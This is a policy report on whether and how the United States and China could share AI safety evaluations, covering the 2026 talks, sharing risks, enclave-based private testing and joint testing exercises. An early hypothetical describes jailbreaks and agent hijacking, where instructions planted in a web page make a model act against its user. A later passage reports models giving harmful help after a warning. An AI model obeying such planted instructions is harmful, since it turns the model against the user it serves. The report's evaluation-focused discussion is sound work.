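# Sharing AI safety evaluations between rival states, and what happens when the results are used politically

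## What it means to share a safety evaluation, and where the United States and China stand

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Developers test their own models, and since 2023 several governments have run tests too. A government shares an evaluation when it gives another government the method, the questions, the score or a report that something went wrong. The United States and China compete to build the most capable models, and in 2026 they agreed to talk about the risks. Officials in each country also treat the other's products as a security problem, so they can use a test result that would help a developer fix a model to justify keeping that model out of a market.

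Suppose a government laboratory tests a model built in the rival country. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without permission. The testers send it a few hundred requests for help with serious crimes, and it refuses nearly all of them. Then they add a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request it is meant to refuse, and it complies with most. They also try agent hijacking, in which they plant instructions in a web page that the model reads while working as a user's agent, and the model acts on those instructions against the user.

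The developer, the rival government and the testers' own government each have a reason to hear about the result, but they need different information. The developer needs the exact inputs, which it could use to train a sturdier version, though copies that people have already downloaded would not change. The rival government would want to know whether its own agencies run the model. The testers' government will ask the same about its agencies, and perhaps whether to adopt a restrictive measure, which is a legal act that limits the purchase, import, hosting, export or use of a model. A purchasing office needs to know how the alternatives did, because a high failure rate for the foreign model is a poor reason to switch if domestic models fail as often under the same attack. In this report, politicisation means choosing, framing or using a test result for a purpose the test does not support, or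 holding a rival to a standard that nobody applies at home.

The United States and China have each published findings about the other's AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has published tests of Chinese models. The China National Vulnerability Database, a register of software flaws, listed what it described as a backdoor in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese company Alibaba then barred its internal use. The listing concerned a security hole in a product, which is narrower than a safety evaluation, and the ban was a company's decision and not a law. Still, a finding about a rival's model soon led to its exclusion. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, recounts the episode in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite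 Mutual Distrust* (2026) and worries that a run of such moves on both sides could undo the official talks.

### Six things that can be shared

Agreeing on vocabulary requires the least disclosure, since two governments can define "incident", "loss of control" or "severe" without revealing anything about a model. Agreement is still hard, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which English speakers keep apart, and the two governments do not even agree on a name for the subject. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that, in their accounts of the September 2026 summit, the Chinese foreign ministry wrote of a dialogue on "AI", while the White House wrote of "super intelligence" and added that both leaders had agreed to use that term.

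Governments can also share their test methods. A written method states what the test is for, how to score answers, and which harness to use. The harness is the software around a model during a test: its prompts, tools, memory and limits. The method also states how much elicitation the testers should attempt, meaning how hard they should try to bring out the model's full ability. These details can change a score substantially. A model that gets ten attempts and a code interpreter will look more capable than the same model with one attempt and no tools. A second team can check a result only if it has the method, and a result counts as reproducible when another team obtains it from the same model with the same written method. Sharing methods mostly reveals what a government worries about and how skilled its testers are.

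Test questions are more sensitive. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models, and it loses its value once developers train on the tasks, even by accident. Testers therefore withhold some questions from developers, and a test made up of these questions is called a held-out test. A government that shares such questions with a rival has to trust that the rival won't pass them to its own companies. Questions about weapons or hacking carry a second risk, because readers can learn something from a good question.

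Results are scores for a named model on a named date. A government that shares results for its own country's models tells a rival how strong they are and where they are weak. If it shares results for the rival's models, it reveals how much it has learned about them. A score without its method is close to useless as evidence, because the recipient cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a test designed to make the model look weak.

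Access to models means letting a foreign team run the tests itself. American testers have easier access than Chinese ones, because Chinese companies have released some of their strongest models as open-weight models, which the Americans can download. The leading American models are mostly closed, so a Chinese laboratory can test them only through the developer's service and on the developer's terms. American companies also fear distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, and wide testing access would give testers more outputs to train on. According to Xiao, the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sharpened a debate in Washington over whether Chinese firms had distilled American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards.

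Incident reports describe model failures that were not a planned part of a test, including what failed, when, and on whose systems. They can expose weaknesses in both the model and the systems it reached that have already been exploited once. The ranking is rough at this end, because a bare message that an intrusion was an accident reveals less than a week of access to an unreleased model.

Chinese scholars have publicly asked for several of these things. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants mutual exchange on incident reporting, evaluation methods and red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers on a model), provided the United States does not write the framework alone. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, includes her remarks and those of other Chinese experts, with a caution that these views are not government policy.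 Xiao's longer list adds a shared classification of risks, common expectations for testing before release, and a joint technical working group that meets regularly. Neither scholar asks for the other side's test questions or for access to its closed models.

### The bodies that would do the sharing

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Since then, its job has been to test American models under voluntary agreements with their developers and to assess rival countries' models, including for backdoors and foreign influence. It can test models, publish results and give advice, but it cannot license or ban models. The Commerce Department has stronger powers, including export controls on advanced chips, so CAISI's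 findings can easily reach officials who can restrict trade.

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models before and after release by arrangement with the developers and has no power to stop a release. Sharing between Britain and its ally the United States has already extended to joint access to unreleased closed models, with their two institutes testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI together in late 2024.

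China has no single body that matches CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of universities and research institutes that presented itself in Paris in February 2025, represents Chinese safety research abroad and acts as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its members do the testing. They include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. None of these bodies can approve or ban a model, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must complete a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion. That assessment covers forbidden political content as well as dangerous uses, so an American tester who received a Chinese safety score would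 need to know how much of it measured censorship.

Xiao describes a related difficulty as an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialist groups have most of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments have the authority to act in a crisis. Her point applies to both countries, so an agreement between ministries is worth little until it names the technical people who will carry it out.

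China was not a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States, Britain, seven other countries and the European Union launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. China has launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai. Xiao writes that some in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains. The United States and China have no shared forum for testers, so exchange between them depends for now on the direct talks.

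### The official talks, from 2024 to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. Later that year they agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. They then held no formal discussions of AI risks for two years.

President Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026 restarted the process. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no agenda, but Bessent offered a narrow one: keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent also said that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen. By July the plan was to meet in September, shortly before President Xi's visit to the United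 States, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

That meeting took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI only in its last sentence. China's commerce ministry later described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The label matters because the officials who would arrange an exchange of safety tests also negotiate tariffs, so anything one side offers on testing becomes part of negotiations that also cover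 soybeans and chips.

Xi's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September and produced an agreement on AI. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel through which each could warn the other of AI-related incidents. The White House fact sheet matches this account in substance. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained what notice each side would owe the other. As these reports describe them, neither government's summary mentions testing.

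Within days the two sides had also set different limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". On 28 September Guo said China was ready to keep talking to Washington but also called for a system of AI governance centred on the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The two governments could exchange test methods under either position, but a common test adopted through the United Nations would fit only China's.

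Officials first mentioned testing on 10 November, when Bessent gave a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to his prepared text, both governments expected to share best practices for testing and evaluating advanced models before their release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). "Best practices" most naturally means methods, and Bessent did not mention questions, results or access. He was also describing an expectation, and speaking for only one side. The Chinese statements from these months cover risks, governance and human control, but not testing.

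Six days later, and three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. The Treasury, which leads the American side of the AI dialogue, had directed and written the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In September Xiao had advised both governments against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, but the summit went ahead. This is some evidence that chip restrictions do not automatically stop leaders from discussing AI. It is harder to see from outside whether they make technical officials less willing to share anything useful.

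The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that cyberattackers were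 using them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains the military understanding, so it rests on the word of one American official.

The published accounts of Shenzhen do not mention testing. They describe no exchange of methods, no technical working group and no definition of an incident. A further round may have been due on 27 November, the date given in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), which also described preparatory contacts over the agenda and participants. This single report of a plan does not establish that the session took place or what came of it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

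## Choosing what to share and protecting what must stay secret

When Bessent spoke of exchanging "best practices" for testing, he left open how much detail the two sides would go into. A rival could learn a good deal from a working test of hacking skill, but very little from a talk about staffing a test laboratory. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sorts joint work by the risks it might pose to a country that takes part. None of the paper's 22 authors gives a Chinese affiliation, so its list of risks may leave out some that worry Beijing more than Washington.

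### Four risks and four areas of work

Joint safety work could make the world's best models more capable, because techniques that make a model safer sometimes also make it more useful. It could help the rival catch up. It could expose secrets about things other than AI, since researchers who want to estimate how much damage an AI model could do to a country's networks need to know where those networks are weak. And a malicious partner could use the work to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in software that both sides use.

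Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of work against these risks.

| Area | Raises AI capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
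| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or criteria for judging a company's safety plan. They do best because they mostly record what both sides already know. Their weakness is that states and companies have long used standard-setting to favour their own interests.

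Verification means checking a claim, for example about how much computing power went into training a model. The two sides can agree in advance on what the check will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors of a set resolution. Some risk remains. Inspectors in a data centre will notice how its owner guards it, and a partner who helps build the checking tool could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. The paper suggests building such tools in public and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

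Infrastructure, which covers shared computers and software, gets the worst ratings because a computing cluster intended for safety research can train almost any AI model. Software for running tests is much less risky, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has already used British and Singaporean test platforms in a pilot exercise.

Bucknall and colleagues give evaluations a single rating, although the tests differ widely. Testing a model for false or biased answers requires no secret knowledge, but testing whether it can help with weapons or hacking may require a lot. They advise rivals to start with the harmless tests, and also see little danger in joint research on the theory of testing. Overall, they favour cooperation on verification and protocols, but don't rule out the other two areas.

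These ratings are expert judgements, and the paper does not measure benefits. Protocols are rated safest largely because they contain so little that is new, so a government that simply picked the lowest-risk row in the table would share what its rival already knows.

### How a test can teach the danger it looks for

When specialists write a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, they will concentrate on the steps where an amateur would normally fail, because help with those steps adds the most danger. The questions then amount to a list of the main obstacles, and the scoring guide explains how to get past them. A person could therefore learn from these documents without using a model.

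A further problem with tests of hacking skill is that developers can use them to train models to hack. In a typical test, the model tries to break into a practice system, and software checks whether it got in. A developer can run the same exercise thousands of times and train the model on the successful attempts. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives evaluations of offensive cyber ability as an example of safety work that someone could repurpose, because they could help train that ability into a system. Bucknall and colleagues point out that even if nobody trains on the questions, a developer can use a reliable score to see whether its attempts to build a dangerous capability are working.

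Sharing elicitation methods, which testers use to get the most out of a model, can also be risky even when the test questions are harmless, because the methods may help a rival build a better model. For example, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposes a rule of thumb for deciding what to share. Sheehan writes that if a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. The figures are illustrative, and there is no agreed scale for measuring safety or capability. The rule also works better for safeguards than for tests, because a test doesn't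 itself change a model, and developers can use the results to make the model either safer or more dangerous. Sheehan accepts that the line between what is and isn't safe to share is sometimes fine, and suggests discussing testing in more general terms when the details look too risky.

RAND is more cautious and advises the United States to consider avoiding technical matters and to talk instead about risk management, incident reporting or how to run a safety institute. It accepts as partly true the objection that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter if progress at the leading companies becomes much faster. On that view, the case for withholding a test weakens once the rival has an equivalent, so officials would need to keep checking whether it does.

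### Proposals for a limited exchange

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country tests its models and adds safeguards because it sees a benefit to its own security, whatever the other does. The two sides still meet to share warnings of new threats and ways of detecting dangerous abilities, but neither has to give anything in return. This arrangement avoids promises that depend on the rival's good conduct, which would need verification.

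Such meetings would also help each side learn what the other understands. Sheehan argues that the Americans need not believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but that a long technical conversation will usually show whether those officials have thought about it. This is modest evidence, because a well-briefed delegation can understand a risk while the companies at home ignore it. Sheehan admits that understanding a risk does not guarantee action.

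In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) adopt the parallel approach and propose starting with hacking, with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and with unreliable output that could damage critical infrastructure. Specialists from both governments would compare test protocols and red-teaming methods, and would leave out export controls, access to American models and any pressure on China to stop releasing open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander also stress the choice of delegates. They say that in Geneva in 2024 the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. The same could easily happen again, because the September 2026 session took place inside trade talks.

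The American proposals differ on how much technical detail staff should discuss. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical staff to compare how they test for weapons risks, while RAND would rather keep such staff away from technical detail. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further than either, proposing that the dialogue include shared AI research. In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Zheng Youde (郑友德) describes a limit on this idea, under which the two countries would share research on controlling models only where the gain in safety clearly exceeds the risk of spreading capabilities. Zheng himself would keep model weights, trade secrets and sensitive training data out of any cooperation.

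Liu Chong proposes a Chinese version that starts with shared terms for risk. He directs a technology and strategy centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with links to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean news report by 최 that relies on the South China Morning Post, says he made the proposal just after the September summit. Liu says the two countries need a set of risk terms that officials, companies and researchers on both sides understand in the same way, but need not share core technology or model parameters, or follow the same industrial policy. He doubts that anyone can draw fixed red lines while the technology changes so quickly, and prefers a system in which the response rises and falls with the risk.

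His examples go well beyond a glossary, though. Liu wants common criteria for when a model's autonomy becomes dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. Each side would give up little by agreeing on a definition of "dangerous autonomy", but a shared criterion for stopping a training run comes close to an agreement to limit AI development, which MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep out of the talks. Liu also says that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks because so many of their best models are closed. His point about secrecy is fair, but it means American companies would have to disclose more. American officials are likely to ask what an institute with ties to an intelligence agency would do with the disclosures.

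Li Yan (李豔), a colleague of Liu's at CICIR, proposes in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* that the two countries notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. She also says they should avoid turning technical and safety standards into weapons or dividing them between rival blocs.

Work on common terms has already begun. Since October 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security, and each has published three reports on terminology. The fact that they published separately suggests that a single text would be hard to agree on. Xiao, in an article on the CISS website, suggests borrowing the International AI Safety Report's categories of misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. Chinese and American experts both contributed to that report's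 interim edition in 2024, so neither government would be accepting the other's list.

For a paper on promising topics for US–China dialogues on AI, Saad Siddiqui and seven colleagues (2025) compared the vocabulary of more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries, reading them in the original languages. They found at least moderate overlap in every major category of risk except privacy. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, before AI agents that act on their own became common. Even where the wording overlaps, two governments that both say systems should be "reliable" can disagree about whether a particular failure is serious enough to contact each other about.

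### What the United States did with nuclear locks

American officials have shared safety technology with a more dangerous rival before. In the early 1960s, they shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These coded locks prevent anyone without authorisation from detonating a nuclear weapon. An accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so a safer Soviet arsenal was in the American interest.

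According to RAND, earlier contact between experts on the two sides helped to make this possible. When the United States later considered sharing with China and Pakistan, the circumstances also tended to favour it, but the lack of such contact hindered it. RAND therefore argues for regular meetings with Chinese specialists now, even if they achieve little at first. American officials also feared that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it would keep them closer to readiness, which would increase the overall danger. The same could happen with AI if better safeguards encouraged an army to trust a model that remained unreliable.

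Drawing on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, Bucknall and colleagues add a technical reason for the Soviet case: the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapon. The comparison with AI is weakest here, because an engineer could describe the lock without describing the bomb, but someone who describes a good test for hacking ability has to describe hacking. The history supports sharing safeguards that are separate from the capability, such as procedures for shutting down an agent or protecting stored weights, much more than it supports sharing weapons-related tests.

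### Who can test whose models

American testers can examine most Chinese models without an agreement. They can download a copy, ask it any question without the developer knowing, and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. MacCarthy and Schonander write that almost all of China's models are open, and they doubt that China would stop releasing models this way, since open release spreads its technology at home and abroad.

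Two of the leading American companies exclude most Chinese users. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, and since September 2025 Anthropic's terms have barred companies under majority Chinese ownership wherever they are based. Some people evidently get around such rules, since Alibaba has banned the use of Claude. But a public laboratory can hardly base an official finding on an account that breaks the terms of service.

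Access to the most capable models is more restricted. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos to the public, after the model had found unknown flaws in widely used software. It gave a group of organisations access so that they could repair their systems. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards against dangerous requests, but withdrew it after an American export-control order. By mid-July, the government had lifted its controls on Fable 5 but still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who called Chinese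 access "politically radioactive" on the American side.

An account with the developer of a closed American model would not give Chinese testers the freedom that American testers already have with Chinese open-weight models. Each question sent to a closed model passes through the developer's computers, so running a held-out test reveals it to the developer. The developer can also change the model between runs or put filters in front of it, and the tester may never find out. Chinese testers have the same freedom only with American open-weight models.

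Washington already has much of the access it would want to China's open models, so Beijing cannot offer that access in exchange for a look at the closed American ones. Beijing also has grounds to distrust a comparison in which American testers probed Chinese models freely while nobody in China could check the American models' scores. If Chinese companies began to keep their best models closed, both governments would have the same access problem and more reason to look for a solution.

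### A test that hides both the questions and the weights

Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Engineering could provide part of that protection for tests.

Suppose Chinese testers have written 1,000 questions that they refuse to reveal, and an American company refuses to hand over its model's weights. They can still test the model on those questions if they have two tools.

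One tool is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. A public formula turns a file of any size into a short string, usually of 256 bits. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different string, and with a sound formula, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint or to make another file that matches. The other tool is a secure enclave, a sealed area within a processor. The chip encrypts whatever the enclave holds in memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip also contains a signing key that the manufacturer has certified.

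The test would then run as follows.

1. The two sides agree on the harness and the scoring program, read every line of the code, and publish its fingerprint.
2. The testers add a long random string to their question file and publish the fingerprint of the result. Without the random string, the company could guess at likely questions and check whether the fingerprint matched. The company publishes a fingerprint of its weights in the same way.
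3. The program starts inside the enclave. The chip takes the fingerprint of the code that has actually loaded and signs it, a step known as attestation. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the published one.
4. Each side sends its file in encrypted form and releases the key only to the enclave. The program takes the fingerprints of both files again and stops if either differs from the published one.
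5. The model answers the questions and the program scores the answers. No transcript leaves the enclave.
6. The chip signs a short statement that contains the score, the date and all three fingerprints. The program then erases the questions and the weights.

Afterwards the company cannot claim that the testers used a different model, and the testers cannot replace the questions if they dislike the score. The score reveals very little. A test with 1,000 questions, each marked right or wrong, has 1,001 possible totals, so one total carries at most about 10 bits of information, while a list of which answers were right could carry 1,000 bits. Repeated runs can reveal more, so the two sides would have to agree on the number of runs in advance.

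Researchers have built parts of this. Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2024 proof of concept from OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, as early evidence that a secure environment can keep test data private. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype for an auditor and a developer who do not trust each other, and used it to run common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. The prototype shows that the procedure can work, but the developer had no secret weights to protect. A trial between rivals would put a secret frontier model and a secret weapons test on the same machine. Other researchers replace the enclave with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a score is correct without revealing anything else. This removes the need to trust a chip, but it takes far more computing, and the developer usually runs the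 model and therefore sees the questions.

The enclave method depends on trusting the company that made the chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, the main suppliers of processors with this feature for large AI models, are all American, and their certificates make the signature believable. Chinese officials would have to trust that no American agency could obtain a signing key. Americans would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. The two sides could run the test twice, once on each country's hardware, and accept the score only if the results matched. That would make forging a score harder but weaken secrecy, because the questions and weights would be only as safe as the less trustworthy of the two chips.

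Security also depends on who holds the machine. In October 2025, security researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server attaches inexpensive equipment to its memory. They recovered secret keys from enclaves on current Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. A rival government that hosted the test in its own data centre would have the access and money to do the same. A neutral site guarded by both sides would be safer, but it would need staff whom both governments accept.

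Even a perfect enclave would only verify the score of one model file. The service that people use adds instructions and filters to the model, and the developer may update the weights a week later. To connect the score with the product, the developer would have to run the public service on attested hardware too, or let testers compare a sample of the service's answers with those of the tested file. The secrecy also stops anyone reading the transcripts to find out why a model failed, or whether a fault in the harness caused the failure. The method therefore suits fixed questions that a program can mark, but it is a poor fit for finding new jailbreaks, because the tester has to read each reply before writing the next attack.

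### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests, because each wanted to measure the other's explosions without showing its own bombs. Neither country had ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic recordings made far away. The rock beneath the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a bomb of a given size produced a stronger signal there. Experts disagreed about how much to correct for this, and the accusation of cheating depended on the correction.

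In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's scientists measure one nuclear explosion at each country's test site, with a planned size of 100 to 150 kilotons. Soviet scientists took their instruments to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and American scientists took theirs to Semipalatinsk for a test on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a hole drilled close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and electrical pulses recorded how quickly the cable shortened. A larger explosion crushes the cable faster. The Soviet team used its own instruments, which worked on the same principle. Distant seismic stations also recorded both explosions, so scientists could compare the seismic estimates with the on-site measurements.

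Each side admitted foreign scientists and their equipment to a secret site, described the local geology, and handed over the yields of five earlier explosions there, which helped the other side calibrate its seismic estimates. Neither side disclosed the design of its bomb. Cables so close to a nuclear explosion can pick up electrical signals that reveal something about the device, and later verification rules let the host install equipment that kept such signals out of the visitors' recordings.

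Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed those rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. The rules gave each side the right to take measurements at close range when the other planned an explosion above 50 kilotons. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control, which seems right, though negotiations on verification had begun in 1987 and relations were improving anyway. The two sides made little use of the new rights. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, before the treaty came into force, and the United States held its last in September 1992.

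The scientists of 1988 had an easier task than AI testers would have. They were measuring a single physical quantity, and the treaty already set a limit on it. The test explosions they measured were also what the treaty limited. An agreement on AI would have to cover the models that people actually use, which the developer can change after the testers leave.

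## Agreeing on a common test and getting the same result twice

In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean government testers gave the same school maths problems to the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. The Americans found that it solved 96.4 per cent of them, the British 94.8 and the Singaporeans 89.9. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same eight. They then exchanged code and transcripts to look for the cause. Their programs differed in how they picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how much they let the model write. After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2.

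This was the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which describes it in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The three governments were on good terms, the model was public and the questions came from a published benchmark, so nobody had anything to hide. A rival who saw only the first set of scores might still have suspected that one team had rigged its test.

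### What two testers must write down

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for testers that covers most of the choices below.

| Choice | What the two teams should agree in writing |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, the company that hosts it, and any compression of its parameters |
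| Harness | The prompts, tools, memory and length limits, and the version of the code |
| Elicitation | How much work testers may put into prompts, on which questions, and how much reasoning the model may do |
| Attempts | The number of tries at each task, and whether the score is their average or their best |
| Language | Who translates the questions, and who checks the answers in each language |
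| Scoring | What counts as a right answer, and how humans will check an automatic judge |
| Cheating | What counts as cheating, who looks for it, and whether it counts as a failure, a success or no result |
| Refusals | Whether the safeguards are on, and how a refusal affects the score |

Testers can end up running different versions of a model under the same name. Hosting companies can run the same open-weight model with different length limits, or store its parameters at lower precision to save computing power, and this may weaken its abilities. The network therefore advises testers to begin with a small trial and to investigate if the score is far from the developer's own. Testers often set the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero, but the output can still vary because the host processes several requests at once.

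Testers need a separate set of practice questions for elicitation. If they keep adjusting their prompts until the model does well on the final questions, the score partly measures the adjusting. According to the guide, this is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final run.

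The right way to score a refusal depends on what the test measures. A refusal is a success when testers want to know whether a model's safeguards work. When they want to know whether the model could help make a nerve agent, a refusal hides the answer and can make the model seem less capable than it is.

The network wants testers to score every model's answers in the same way, but it accepts different prompts and settings for different models if the aim is to find out the most that each can do. In the first exercise, the British team gave Llama 73.3 out of 100 on a reading test, the Singaporeans 77.5 and the Americans 82.7. The Americans had spent longer on their prompts and asked the model to reason before answering, while the others gave it basic instructions. Nobody had made a mistake this time. The teams reported the range because they found it more informative than a single figure. If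 the test had measured a dangerous skill, the highest figure would have mattered most, since a determined attacker would work on the prompts too.

### Two more exercises, in ten languages and with agents

Nine of the network's members, not including the United States, took part in a second exercise led by Singapore in early 2025. The group tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages including Mandarin (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and human reviewers then checked its judgments.

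The judge disagreed with the reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese responses and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help, and the judge had accepted the response because of the warning.

Differences in national law also caused problems. The Canadian team, which reviewed the Cantonese responses, found that a question about the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for misuse, because the copyright had expired in Canada. American and Chinese testers would face such problems far more often, because Chinese rules forbid political content that American law protects.

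The third exercise, by the same nine members, tested agents, which are harder to test than chatbots. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several agents, adds "a lot more sources of variance" to the result. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the exercise, which had two parts.

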